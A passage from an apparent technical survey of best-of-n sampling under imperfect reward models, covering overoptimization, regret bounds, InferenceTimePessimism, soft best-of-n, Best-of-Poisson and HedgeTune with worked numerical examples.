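| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 23 |
| 0.3 | 259 |
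| 0.2 | about 268,000 |

A developer who estimated the spread gap as 0.3 when it was really 0.4 would expect the crossover more than ten times too late.

Yano and colleagues point out that n* is an approximate scale, not the best budget. In the case with n* = 23, if half of the answers are correct, σc = 1 and σw = 1.4, best-of-n is right 50% of the time at n = 1 and 61% at n = 2, by numerical integration. Its accuracy peaks at about 67% near n = 8 and is still about 64% at n*. Selection does net harm only beyond 200 samples, where accuracy drops below 50%. High scores are more likely to belong to wrong answers than to right ones only above about 3.9, which roughly 1 answer in 450 reaches.

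The same four outcomes are possible as before, but the effect of a second sample and the behavior at large n depend on different properties of the scores. A second sample helps if ranking accuracy, the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one, is above one half. At large n, accuracy depends on the upper tails of the two score distributions. If neither group dominates the top scores, accuracy settles somewhere between 0 and 1, as with the Laplace errors above. For normal distributions, this happens only if correct and incorrect answers have identical score distributions.

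Even when correct answers tend to win as n grows, an imperfect selector fails more often than a perfect one. A perfect selector fails only if none of the n answers is correct, so its failure rate shrinks exponentially with n. Yano and colleagues found a much slower decline when the scores of correct and wrong answers follow normal distributions with means μc and μw and the same standard deviation σ. The failure rate then falls roughly in proportion to exp(−((μc − μw)/σ)·√(2·log n)). If half of the answers are correct and the means are one standard deviation apart, this approximation gives a failure rate of 5.6% at n = 64 and 2.4% at n = 1,024, while a perfect selector would fail less than once in a million trials at n = 20. Gui and colleagues derived the same rate from their error model.

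### What a pool of samples can't rule out

All of these results depend on the top of the score distribution, and that is the part a developer sees least of. Suppose two reward models have the same calibration curve except in the top share δ of scores. Gui and colleagues proved that their true rewards at budget n differ by at most

(range of the true reward) · (1 − (1 − δ)^n).

The second factor is the chance that at least one of the n draws comes from the top δ. For a defect in the top 0.1%, that chance is 1.6% at n = 16, 6% at n = 64, 23% at n = 256 and 63% at n = 1,000.

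So even if every answer in the top 0.1% is wrong, success at n = 16 drops by at most 1.6 percentage points. In a test on 500 prompts with a success rate near 70%, the standard error is about 2 points, so the developer would probably miss the defect. At n = 1,000, the defect affects most of the results. The same bound applies to improvements. In the example with two turning points, the good answers in the top 0.1% add less than 3 points at n = 47, where V(n) is lowest, but they account for the whole recovery by n = 1,500.

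Rare scoring accidents behave the same way. Suppose a reward model has Gaussian errors except on 1 answer in 10,000, where the error is heavy-tailed. At n = 64, these accidents change the success rate by at most 0.64 percentage points. But as n grows, nearly all of the extreme scores come from accidents, and the true reward of the selected answer eventually returns to that of a random answer. Halving the accident rate doesn't prevent this and only doubles the n at which the bound reaches a given size.

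A developer with graded answers can look for signs of overoptimization by plotting, on a logarithmic scale, the share of wrong answers that score above each level. The line keeps getting steeper if the errors are Gaussian, becomes straight if they are Laplace, and flattens out if they are heavy-tailed. But the plot ends at the highest score in the pool, and a pool of 256 answers to a prompt has about a 77% chance of containing none from the top 0.1% of scores for that prompt.

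Gui and colleagues turned this into a general result. For any pool size K and any margin of error, however small, another calibration curve gives the same true reward within that margin at every pool size up to K, but does no better than random selection at large pool sizes. So a true reward that rises all the way to n = 256 doesn't guarantee a good result at n = 1,000.

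## Worst-case guarantees and the dispute over whether best-of-n is optimal

A developer can often estimate a reward model's average error on ordinary answers, but can't observe the very top of the score distribution. Worst-case analysis uses that average to work out how much damage errors of that size could do if they fell in the most harmful places. Two teams, both including Adam Block, have applied this analysis to best-of-n. The first proved in 2025 that best-of-n falls short of the best possible method, and the second proved in 2026 that it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Both results can be true because the teams measure success and error differently.

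### Regret, coverage and error

Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns on average than a chosen better policy, called the comparator. If the comparator's answers average a true reward of 0.9 and best-of-n's average 0.7, the regret is 0.2.

The comparator could be a policy that always answers correctly. But if the reference model almost never produces a correct answer, no selection method can keep up with that comparator at a realistic n. Coverage measures this obstacle. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define it as

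C = the average of π*(y)/π(y) over the comparator's answers y,

where π*(y) is the probability of answer y under the comparator and π(y) its probability under the reference model. A large C means poor coverage. If 1 in 10 of the reference model's answers is correct and the comparator returns a random correct one, each of its answers is 10 times as likely as before, so C = 10.

A stricter measure, C_max, is the largest ratio for any single answer. It is also 10 in that example, but it can be much larger than C. Suppose a comparator mostly behaves like the reference model, but gives 1% of its probability to answers that the reference model produces once in 100,000 replies. The comparator is 1,000 times as likely to produce those answers, so C_max is 1,000, while C is only about 11.

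Huang and colleagues measure the reward model's error by ε, the root-mean-square difference between the proxy reward and the true reward on answers from the reference model. Their upper bounds on regret hold for every true reward and every reward model with an error of at most ε. Their lower bounds show that the regret is at least a certain size for at least one such pair. Neither kind of bound describes the regret with a typical reward model.

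### Two terms that pull against each other

For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n satisfies

regret ≲ C/n + √(n·ε²).

The first term is the loss from not finding good answers, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the loss from scorer error. By the factor-n limit, the average squared error among the winners is at most n·ε². The average error can't exceed the square root of the average squared error, so it is at most √(n·ε²).

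With C = 2 and ε = 0.01, and with the missing constants set to 1, the terms come out as follows.

| Sample budget n | Cost of missing good answers | Cost of scorer error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.020 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.040 | 0.17 |
| 54 | 0.037 | 0.073 | 0.11 |
| 256 | 0.008 | 0.160 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

The numbers only illustrate the shape of the bound, but in this example the bound gives no guarantee at n = 10,000 when the scorer is off by 0.01 on ordinary answers.

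Huang and colleagues also proved that for every n, there is a problem on which best-of-n's regret is about ε√n, up to logarithms, so the second term does grow with n in the worst case. As an invented example with n = 100, suppose 99% of answers are worth 0.8 and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1% are worth 0.7, but their scores are just above 0.8. The root-mean-square error is 0.01. Best-of-100 returns one of the overrated answers 63% of the time, so its average true reward is 0.737, against 0.799 for a single random answer. At n = 10,000, the most damaging flaw with the same root-mean-square error would be rarer and much larger, with 1 answer in 10,000 overrated by a full point.

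The best n is roughly (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a regret of roughly (C·ε²)^(1/3). For fixed C, this regret shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues also showed that when C is at least 16, no method that can only draw samples and score them can guarantee a regret below √C·ε/4. This limit shrinks faster, in proportion to ε, which leaves a gap between the two. Making the reward model ten times as accurate cuts the limit by a factor of 10 but the best-of-n regret by a factor of only 4.6.

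A better proof can't close the gap for best-of-n. On some problems, no method that draws n samples can get its regret below about 1/n, because it hasn't seen enough answers. On others, best-of-n has a regret of about ε√n. The first bound falls as n grows and the second rises, so the worst case is smallest where they are equal, at n = ε^(−2/3), and the regret there is about ε^(2/3). At ε = 0.01, that means about 22 samples and a regret of about 0.046.

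This theorem shows only that every n is bad for some problem, and that problem can depend on n. So a developer who knows only C and ε can't choose an n that is good on every problem. The theorem doesn't cover a developer who chooses n by grading answers on the actual task.

Best-of-n also does much better if C_max is small. The chance of missing good answers then shrinks like e^(−n/C_max) instead of 1/n, so a small n is enough and less scorer error builds up. The regret at the best n is about ε·√(C_max·log(1/ε)), which is the ideal dependence on ε except for the logarithm.

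### Separating compute from caution

In best-of-n, the number n sets both how widely the system searches and how heavily it relies on the reward model. Huang and colleagues designed an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that controls these separately, using the sample budget n to set the extent of the search and a second parameter, β, to limit reliance on the reward model.

The algorithm aims to find the policy that maximizes average proxy reward minus β times the χ² divergence from the reference model. This divergence is half the average of (w − 1)² over the reference model's answers, where w(y) is how many times likelier the policy is than the reference model to produce answer y. The average scorer error among a policy's answers is at most ε·√(average of w²), with w² also averaged over the reference model's answers, so the penalty limits the damage that scorer error can do.

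KL divergence gives a much weaker limit. The policy in the earlier heavy-tail example has a KL divergence of at most 0.04 nats, but its χ² divergence is about 500 billion.

The solution to the penalized problem has a simple form. An answer's probability is multiplied by

w(y) = max(0, (score(y) − λ)/β),

where λ is a normalizing constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Answers that score below λ are never returned, and above λ the weight rises in a straight line. The algorithm approximates this policy in four steps.

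1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the average weight of the n answers is 1. Sorting the scores makes this quick.
3. Compute M = (R − λ)/β, the weight of an answer with the maximum possible reward R.
4. Go through a second batch of n answers in order and accept each with probability w/M. Return the first accepted answer, or one spare draw if the algorithm accepts none.

Step 4 is rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from one distribution using samples from another. Suppose β = 0.2, the maximum reward is 1, and four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Then λ is 0.33 and M is 3.33.

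| Score | Weight w | Chance of acceptance when reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 1.33 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 2.33 | 70% |

With β = 0.05 the algorithm would accept only the answer that scores 0.8. A smaller β makes it greedier.

For rewards between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than 1 + 1/β times as likely, however large n is. At β = 0.2 this cap is 6, whereas the cap for best-of-n is n itself. Once n is large enough for rejection sampling to work, which takes roughly 1/β samples, Huang and colleagues' bound is

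regret ≲ √C·ε + β·C + ε²/β.

The bound doesn't depend on n. A method with this property is called scaling-monotonic. Actual quality can still drop as n grows if it starts above the bound, but it can't drop below the bound. The best β is about ε/√C. For ε = 0.01 and C = 2, each term is about 0.014 and the sum is 0.04, compared with 0.11 for best-of-n at its best n. The regret is proportional to ε, which is the best possible rate.

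InferenceTimePessimism needs about √C/ε samples, or 141 in the example, while best-of-n did best with 54. Huang and colleagues proved that any method with the optimal rate needs at least about 1/ε samples. They also point out that a KL penalty, which leads to the policy behind soft best-of-n, can miss the optimal regret whatever the value of β. Rejection sampling from that policy takes at least about e^(1/β) samples, which is 22,000 at β = 0.1.

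### Tests on questions with checkable answers

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on school mathematics word problems from GSM8K, college mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU benchmark, and harder problems from the MATH benchmark. They generated about 20,000 answers per question and repeatedly drew subsets to simulate different budgets. Four reward models scored the answers, ranging in size from OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, to ARMO-RM.

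With OASST on GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while its average proxy reward kept rising. The accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism rose and then levelled off. The table gives the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to the reference model, at a budget of 8,192 samples. Standard errors are between 0.8 and 2.

| Reference model | OASST, best-of-n | OASST, InferenceTimePessimism | ARMO-RM, best-of-n | ARMO-RM, InferenceTimePessimism |
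|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

When the reward model was poor, cautious selection avoided a loss but gained little. With ARMO-RM, which ranks these answers much better, best-of-8,192 was ahead for all four models, by a wide margin for Mistral-7B.

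Across the 44 combinations of task, reward model and reference model, InferenceTimePessimism scored higher in 28, best-of-n scored higher in 15, and they tied in one. Many of the differences are within the noise. The comparison also favors the new algorithm, because Huang and colleagues report its best β but fix best-of-n at n = 8,192, where they expected it to overoptimize. In an appendix, they write that best-of-n with a properly tuned n performed about as well. A small trial on 128 open-ended questions, judged by another language model, was too noisy to distinguish between the methods.

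InferenceTimePessimism was less sensitive to its setting, β. It overoptimized less than best-of-n over a range of β values, although avoiding the decline entirely usually required tuning. The lower sensitivity helps developers who can't grade answers at every budget, but the experiments don't show that the method reaches a higher peak than best-of-n.

They attribute this to the main tests, where every answer was either right or wrong. The ideal comparator returns a random correct answer, so all of its answers have the same ratio π*/π, and C equals C_max. In that case, their theorem implies that a tuned best-of-n is near-optimal.

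### The case for best-of-n under win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that average true reward is often the wrong target. Like Gui and colleagues in the BoNBoN paper, they prefer win rate when comparisons are the only data. They define regret as the shortfall in win rate against the reference model, where the true reward determines which response wins.

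They change the measure of error to match, using the pairwise error ε_pw. This is the probability that the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two random answers from the reference model is better. If only one of the two rewards rates the answers as tied, that counts as half a disagreement. Doubling every reward model score can greatly change the squared error, but it doesn't change the pairwise error or the answer that best-of-n returns.

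They also replace C with a measure of excess probability, E(M). This is the share of its probability that the comparator would lose under a cap that stops it from making any answer more than M times as likely as under the reference model. For the comparator that returns a random correct answer when 1 in 10 is correct, E(M) is 0 when M is at least 10. For the comparator with the rare answers, E(100) is 0.009, because 1% of its probability is on answers that are 1,000 times as likely as under the reference model, and the cap leaves only a tenth of that.

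Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound for best-of-n is

win-rate regret ≲ n·ε_pw + E(n).

The first term again comes from the factor-n limit. If two random answers produce a disagreement with probability ε_pw, the winner and a random answer produce one with probability at most n·ε_pw. The second term is the part of the comparator that n samples can't reproduce.

Sriraman and Block then proved that no method based on sampling and scoring can guarantee regret much below the smallest value of M·ε_pw + E(M) over all M. Best-of-n reaches that value, up to a logarithm, when n is well chosen, so it is essentially optimal. But the first term grows with n, so best-of-n still overoptimizes if n is too large.

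### Choosing at random from the top

Their remedy is to draw n answers, keep the ⌈n/M⌉ (n/M rounded up) with the highest scores, and return one of these at random. If n is at most M, this keeps one answer and is ordinary best-of-n. With M = 4 and n = 64, the system returns one of the top 16.

Each answer in the pool now has at most an M/n chance of being returned, whereas best-of-n always returns the highest-scoring one. The n draws give each answer n chances to enter the pool, so its overall probability rises by at most a factor of n · M/n = M. The term n·ε_pw therefore becomes M·ε_pw, which stays fixed as n grows. A larger n only makes the cutoff more accurate, and the bound becomes E(M) + M·ε_pw + 1/n.

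The reward model from the previous section that ranked perfectly except in the top 5%, where every answer was worth 0, shows the difference.

| Sample budget n | Average true reward, best-of-n | Average true reward, random choice from the top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.619 |
| 16 | 0.394 | 0.658 |
| 64 | 0.035 | 0.674 |
| 1,024 | 0.000 | 0.680 |

The top-quarter rule returns a bad answer about 20% of the time at every n from 16 up. It would be useless if the reward model's flaw covered the whole top quarter. With a perfect reward model, it would waste most of the samples, since its average score quantile at n = 64 would be 0.87, compared with 0.985 for best-of-n. So M, like β, needs tuning. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the more common choice where a decline at large n is not a concern.

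As n grows, the rule approaches the same distribution as rewind-and-repeat, which had the worst trade-off between win rate and KL divergence of the three methods compared earlier. It is optimal here because the constraint is on how much likelier any single answer may become, not on KL divergence. If that limit is a factor of M, the best way to raise the proxy reward is to make the top 1/M of answers M times as likely.

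A developer may instead want to beat another model's answers, such as those of a stronger commercial system. The results carry over if the other model is at most L times as likely as the reference model to give any particular answer, but the error terms grow by a factor of up to L. The last term also becomes √(M/n) instead of 1/n. At M = 4 and n = 64 that is 0.25 instead of 0.016, so the guarantee is much weaker at ordinary values of n.

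### Where the two analyses part

When answers are simply right or wrong, it makes no difference whether the target is accuracy or win rate. If a policy is correct with probability a and the reference model with probability p, the policy's win rate is 1/2 + (a − p)/2, so a 10-point gain in accuracy always raises the win rate by 5 points. Both analyses therefore favor a tuned best-of-n in this case, which agrees with the experiments on mathematics.

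Average reward and win rate diverge when the size of a mistake varies. In the earlier case where 1% of answers were worth 0.7 and the rest 0.8, best-of-100 lost only 0.06 of average reward. But its win rate against a single random answer was 19%, because most of the answers it selected were slightly worse than a typical one. A developer would consider this a minor flaw if they cared about average reward, but a severe one if they counted wins.

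Conversely, best-of-n can have a high win rate and a poor average reward. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is seriously harmful, with a true reward of −100, and the reward model gives it the top score. The other answers have true rewards between 0 and 1, and the model ranks them perfectly. Best-of-64 returns the harmful answer 6% of the time. Its win rate is still about 92%, but its average true reward is about −5. Sriraman and Block themselves proved that a small pairwise error can't guarantee a small regret in average reward. If rewards are unbounded, some problems make that regret arbitrarily large for any method.

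The case for win rate is strongest for chat and creative writing, where comparisons are usually the only data. Sriraman and Block showed that the win-rate regret of InferenceTimePessimism can exceed that of the top-fraction rule by any factor, even with the best β. InferenceTimePessimism's weights depend on the sizes of the scores, so stretching part of the scale can change its choices without changing the ranking.

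The case for average reward is strongest when the size of the reward is meaningful, as with the share of tests a program passes, or when rare mistakes are very harmful. Huang and colleagues expect their method to have a clearer advantage under finer grading, for example when graders check a whole proof as well as the final answer. They left that test to future work, and Sriraman and Block's paper is purely theoretical, so neither team has tested the situation where their predictions differ most.

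Sriraman and Block write that, in the existing experiments, optimally tuned best-of-n mostly outperformed the χ² method, either in quality or by needing fewer samples, whereas Huang and colleagues call the two methods similar.

### What the bounds can't show about a real reward model

At realistic error rates, the bounds often guarantee nothing. A reward model that orders 75% of random pairs correctly has a pairwise error of 0.25, so n·ε_pw reaches 1, the largest possible regret in win rate, at n = 4. For right-or-wrong answers, √(n·ε²) reaches 1 at about n = 11 if the scorer has a root-mean-square error of 0.3. In practice, selection often keeps helping at much larger n, as it did for WebGPT at n = 64.

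The bounds are so loose because they use only the average error, and the worst case puts all of that error on the answers that selection is most likely to find. Real errors may not mislead selection. On one GSM8K question that Huang and colleagues examined, every wrong answer had a lower ARMO-RM score than the best correct answers, so a large enough n would always have succeeded. They acknowledge that their method may be overly cautious with such a reward model.

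Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, object that Huang and colleagues' bound depends mostly on coverage and ignores how the scores are spread. In their analysis, best-of-n and its exponential variants have the better bound when very high scores are rare, while the linear weights of InferenceTimePessimism have the better bound when many answers score near the maximum. These are upper bounds, so the method with the better bound isn't necessarily the better method. Other pessimistic rules rely on their own assumptions, such as the Gaussian model in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

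Developers also can't choose a setting from the theory alone, because the best n, β or M depends on the scorer's error and on coverage, which both vary by prompt. Estimating the error requires graded answers, and computing coverage requires knowing how a better policy would answer. Developers therefore have to find the setting by experiment.

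## Experiments with a simulated true reward, and the softer rules tested there

To find the best n by experiment, a developer needs the true reward of a very large number of answers. One data set used in this section holds 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and paying people to grade all 12.6 million would be too expensive. Researchers therefore often treat the scores of a second, stronger reward model as the true reward. Grading then costs almost nothing, but the results measure agreement with that model, whose scores may not match what people want.

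### A reward model in place of the truth

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the pattern for these experiments. The OpenAI team took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from one of the company's earlier projects, called it the gold model, and treated its scores as the true reward. A version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model labelled the better answer in each pair. The team trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labelled pairs. They then selected answers with a proxy and recorded their gold scores, shifted and scaled so that the reference model's average was 0 and the standard deviation was 1.

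OpenAI's April 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes the finite-pool formula from the section on order statistics. With this formula, one graded pool of K answers can be used for every n up to K, whereas running best-of-n separately for each n would waste most of the answers.

The estimate gets less reliable as n approaches K, because the formula gives the top-ranked answer a weight of n/K. In a pool of 60,000 answers, that weight is 1.7% at n = 1,000 but 100% at n = 60,000. The far end of the curve depends on a single answer per prompt, so a reliable estimate there requires many prompts.

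### The best-of-n law

Gao and colleagues found that one formula fitted the gold reward of best-of-n for all their proxies:

gold reward = d·(α − β·d), where d = √KL.

They computed the KL divergence as log n − (n−1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, for example on its size. The first term, α·d, is a gain that grows with the square root of the KL divergence, as Mroueh's ceiling does. The second, β·d², is a loss that grows in proportion to the KL divergence. At large n the KL divergence is about log n − 1, so each doubling of n adds the same 0.69·β to the loss but adds less and less to the gain.

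The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and the gain falls back to zero at d = α/β. Except when n is small, n is roughly e^(KL + 1), so these points can be converted into sample budgets.

| α/β | KL divergence at the peak (nats) | n at the peak | n at which the whole gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 6 | 147 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 25 | 22,000 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 147 | 24 million |
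| 5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 200 billion |

Increasing α/β by 25%, from 4 to 5, raises the best n almost tenfold. A rough estimate of the scorer's quality is therefore not enough to find the best n, but under this law, guessing too high often loses little. At α/β = 4, taking 1,000 samples instead of the optimal 147 loses only about 5% of the peak gain.

The team chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They call this a true advance prediction and report that their laws predicted accurately. According to the post from the same year, OpenAI had found that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall, and best-of-n would need roughly 60,000 samples to reach the same point.

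The formula can't hold for every n, because it falls without limit and the scores of real answers don't. The KL figures are also uncertain. The error bound of Beirami and colleagues guarantees that the formula for the KL divergence is within 0.1 nats at n = 60,000 only if no answer has a probability above about 1 in 70 billion. That is true of long replies but not of short answers to simple instructions. It is safer to treat the law as a formula in n, and d as a convenient rescaling of the axis.

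Larger proxies did better, and α and β changed smoothly with the proxy's size, so the team could predict the peak for a new size. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. One pass over four times as much data improved the gold reward substantially, but four passes over the same data did not improve it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data.

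A 6-billion-parameter reference model gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion one because its answers were better to begin with. Surprisingly, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. For best-of-n, the same KL divergence means the same n.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold reward and to decline from it. When the team plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. Human judges of WebGPT had preferred best-of-64 answers to those from reinforcement learning, so which method does better probably depends on the setup.

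With normally distributed gold rewards and independent Gaussian errors in the proxies, the gold reward would have kept rising. Since it declined, either the errors were not of that kind or something other than noise contributed.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n, which Claudio Mayrink Verdun and colleagues proposed in 2025, draws n answers and scores them as usual, but then picks one at random. Candidate i, with score s_i, is chosen with probability

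e^(λ·s_i) / (e^(λ·s_1) + … + e^(λ·s_n)).

The parameter λ is an inverse temperature. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, so the user gets an ordinary answer from the reference model. As λ grows, the rule approaches best-of-n. Here are the results for the five red wine answers from the first section, where the top-scoring answer recommended bleach.

| λ | Chance of the best answer | Chance of the bleach answer | Average true quality |
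|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 4.4 |
| 0.25 | 24% | 27% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 30% | 49% | 3.9 |
| 3 | 18% | 80% | 1.7 |
| Best-of-5 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

A soft rule avoids the very poor result of best-of-5, but even at its best setting it barely beats picking at random, because there is little to gain when the scorer ranks the worst answer in the pool highest.

The effect of λ depends on the scale of the scores, so theorists usually apply the rule to score quantiles. Verdun and colleagues proved that, with quantile scores, soft best-of-n approaches the exponential tilt of strength λ as n grows. This tilt is the policy with the best trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. The KL divergence between the tilt and soft best-of-n is at most log(1 + (C − 1)/n), where C is the coverage of the tilt. For quantile scores, C is about λ/2 once λ is above about 4, so at λ = 8 and n = 64 the bound is about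 0.05 nats.

So once n is well above λ, drawing more answers changes almost nothing. In the limit, no answer becomes more than about λ times as likely as before, and about 63% of the returned answers come from the top 1/λ of scores. The method's main attraction is that a developer can set n by the computing budget and λ by how far to trust the scorer, as with the χ² rule of Huang and colleagues.

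### What the bounds for soft best-of-n say

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, studied how far soft best-of-n moves the model and how much it loses to scorer error. They replaced both the proxy and the true reward with quantiles, so that both run from 0 to 1. Their bound on the KL divergence from the reference model is

KL ≤ log( n / (1 + (n−1)·e^(−λ)) ).

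The bound on KL divergence is 0 at λ = 0 and log n for ordinary best-of-n, where it exceeds the known formula by almost 1 nat at large n. It can be very loose in between. At n = 64 and λ = 2, the bound is 1.9 nats, while the tilt of that strength has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats.

Their bound on regret, measured against a policy that always returns a top-rated answer, has three terms:

regret ≤ √ε_λ · (√C_proxy + √C_true) + √(2·log(1 + (C_proxy − 1)/n)) + log(C_true)/λ.

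C_true is 1 divided by the probability that the reference model produces an answer with the highest true reward, and C_proxy is defined the same way for the highest proxy score. The second term comes from having only n samples. The third comes from choosing softly and shrinks to zero as λ grows.

The first term is the damage from scorer error, and its size depends on λ through the tilted error

ε_λ = (1/λ) · log( average of e^(λ·(true reward − proxy)²) ).

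For λ close to 0, ε_λ is the ordinary mean squared error on the reference model's answers. As λ grows, large errors count for more, and in the limit ε_λ is the largest squared error on any answer, which is what the best-of-n bound uses. Soft best-of-n therefore has the better bound when the scorer is usually close but sometimes badly wrong, provided that good answers are common enough to keep the third term small. If the scorer has no error, best-of-n has the better bound.

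Aminian and colleagues worked through a numerical case in which each answer is either right or wrong, the reference model is right 5% of the time, n is 256, and the proxy mislabels 5%, 15% or 50% of answers. The formula gives a regret bound of 9.3 for best-of-n at all three error rates. For soft best-of-n at its best λ, the bounds are 5.2, 7.0 and just under 9.3. Regret can't exceed 1 here, so all of these bounds are too loose to be informative.

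In their experiments, they drew up to 256 answers from OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, to prompts from AttaQ, a data set used to test models for unsafe answers. GPT-4o graded the harmlessness of the selected answers as a stand-in for the true reward. With a strong scorer, ArmoRM, selection raised harmlessness from about 0.5 to about 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a weak scorer, Beaver, best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the loss. But harmlessness with Beaver always stayed between roughly 0.48 and 0.52, so both effects were small.

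The team also tried a third scorer, weaker than ArmoRM, and again found that best-of-n's performance declined and that softening helped. For that scorer they plotted only values of λ up to 1, where the top candidate in a pool is at most 2.7 times as likely to be returned as the bottom one, which is close to choosing at random. They found the best λ by a grid search against the judge's grades, and the search would have to be repeated for each new scorer. The χ² method of Huang and colleagues performed about as well in the same tests, and Aminian and colleagues prefer soft best-of-n mainly because it is easier to implement and tune.

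I would not put much weight on small differences between these curves, partly because the grading prompt defines scores from 0 to 2 but then gives the judge 1, 2 and 3 as the possible answers.

### Best-of-Poisson

Best-of-Poisson, from Khalaf and colleagues, has one setting, μ, while soft best-of-n has two, n and λ. The system draws one answer, then a number of extra answers chosen at random from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and returns the highest-scoring answer.

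Randomizing the number of extra draws brings the method close to the exponential tilt. With a fixed number k of extra draws, the chance that all of them fall below quantile u is u^k. Averaging u^k over the Poisson distribution gives e^(−μ(1−u)), which is exponential in u. Including the first draw multiplies this probability by u, so the winner's quantile has cumulative distribution u·e^(μ(u−1)) and density (μu + 1)·e^(μ(u−1)).

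At a win rate of 0.80, Best-of-Poisson needs 4.7 draws on average, compared with 4 for best-of-n. It returns a single draw with no selection about 1 time in 40 and needs eight or more draws about 1 time in 13, so response time and compute vary between requests. The advantage is that its parameter μ can take any value, while n must be a whole number.

The earlier reward model can be used to test how scorer error affects the softer rules. It ranked answers perfectly except in the top 5%, where every answer was worth 0. Each rule is shown at its best setting.

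| Rule | Best setting | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 4 | 0.619 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 4.5 draws on average | 0.596 |
| Soft best-of-n, very large n | λ = 4.5 | 0.590 |
| Random choice from the top share, very large n | top 31% | 0.688 |

Best-of-Poisson and soft best-of-n do slightly worse than plain best-of-4 because, at the same win rate, they return more answers from the very top of the ranking, where the flaw is. Soft best-of-n still does far better than best-of-64, which earns 0.035. In this example, softness makes up for an n that is too large but doesn't beat a well-chosen n. Sriraman and Block's rule, which chooses at random from the top share, does best because it gives the flawed answers no more weight than the good ones just below them.

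### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, HedgeTune, looks for the setting at which a little more selection neither raises nor lowers the true reward. It needs a set of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards. The algorithm converts the proxy scores to quantiles and then solves an equation for the setting. For best-of-n the equation is

∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

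The factor after Q(u) is the rate at which the winner's density changes as n grows. It is negative below u = e^(−1/n) and positive above, so the equation holds when the quality lost from answers that become less likely to win equals the quality gained from answers that become more likely to win. For the reward model with the flawed top 5%, the solution is n = 3.94, which rounds to the correct value of 4.

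The right λ for soft best-of-n makes the covariance between true reward and score quantile average zero, with candidates weighted as the rule weights them at that λ. Higher-scoring candidates in the pool then no longer tend to have higher true reward.

The method requires true rewards, which developers usually lack. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating once with a language model as judge, or with a reward model that needs too much compute for everyday use. The accuracy of that judge or reward model then limits how good the setting can be.

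HedgeTune can also settle on a minimum instead of a maximum, even when the curve has only one turning point. If quality falls and then rises with n, the marginal reward is zero only at the minimum. For soft best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't apply and that simple estimators become numerically unstable.

A developer who has graded a pool of answers can avoid these problems by using the pool formula to compute the average true reward at every n and choosing the n with the highest average. This requires no extra grading and shows the whole curve, including any second peak within the pool.

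### A planted flaw and 32 small scorers

Khalaf and colleagues tested the three rules in two experiments. In the first, they generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post with a small open model, Pythia-1.4B, and scored them with a reward model. They then planted a flaw by making a higher proxy score mean a lower true reward in the top 5% of scores, while the two agreed everywhere else. They repeated this with the top 10%, 15% and 20%. They measured success by the chance that the selected summary's true reward was at least 10% above that of a random summary.

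The true reward of best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson rose and then fell, as intended. When the flaw affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ was about 10% ahead of ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 upward. That gain is measured against best-of-n at the same n, where best-of-n is already past its peak, rather than at a better n. The experiment covers one prompt and a flaw of known shape, so it shows only that tuning works when the error is the kind the method is designed for.

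In the second experiment, the proxies' errors came from training. It used the 12.6 million answers mentioned above, from another Pythia model, and treated a reward model called AlpacaRM as the true reward. The proxies were much smaller, with 44 million parameters. The team trained them on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, with either clean labels or 25% of the labels flipped at random. Four random seeds for each combination gave 32 proxies, and each scored 12,600 answers to 800 prompts.

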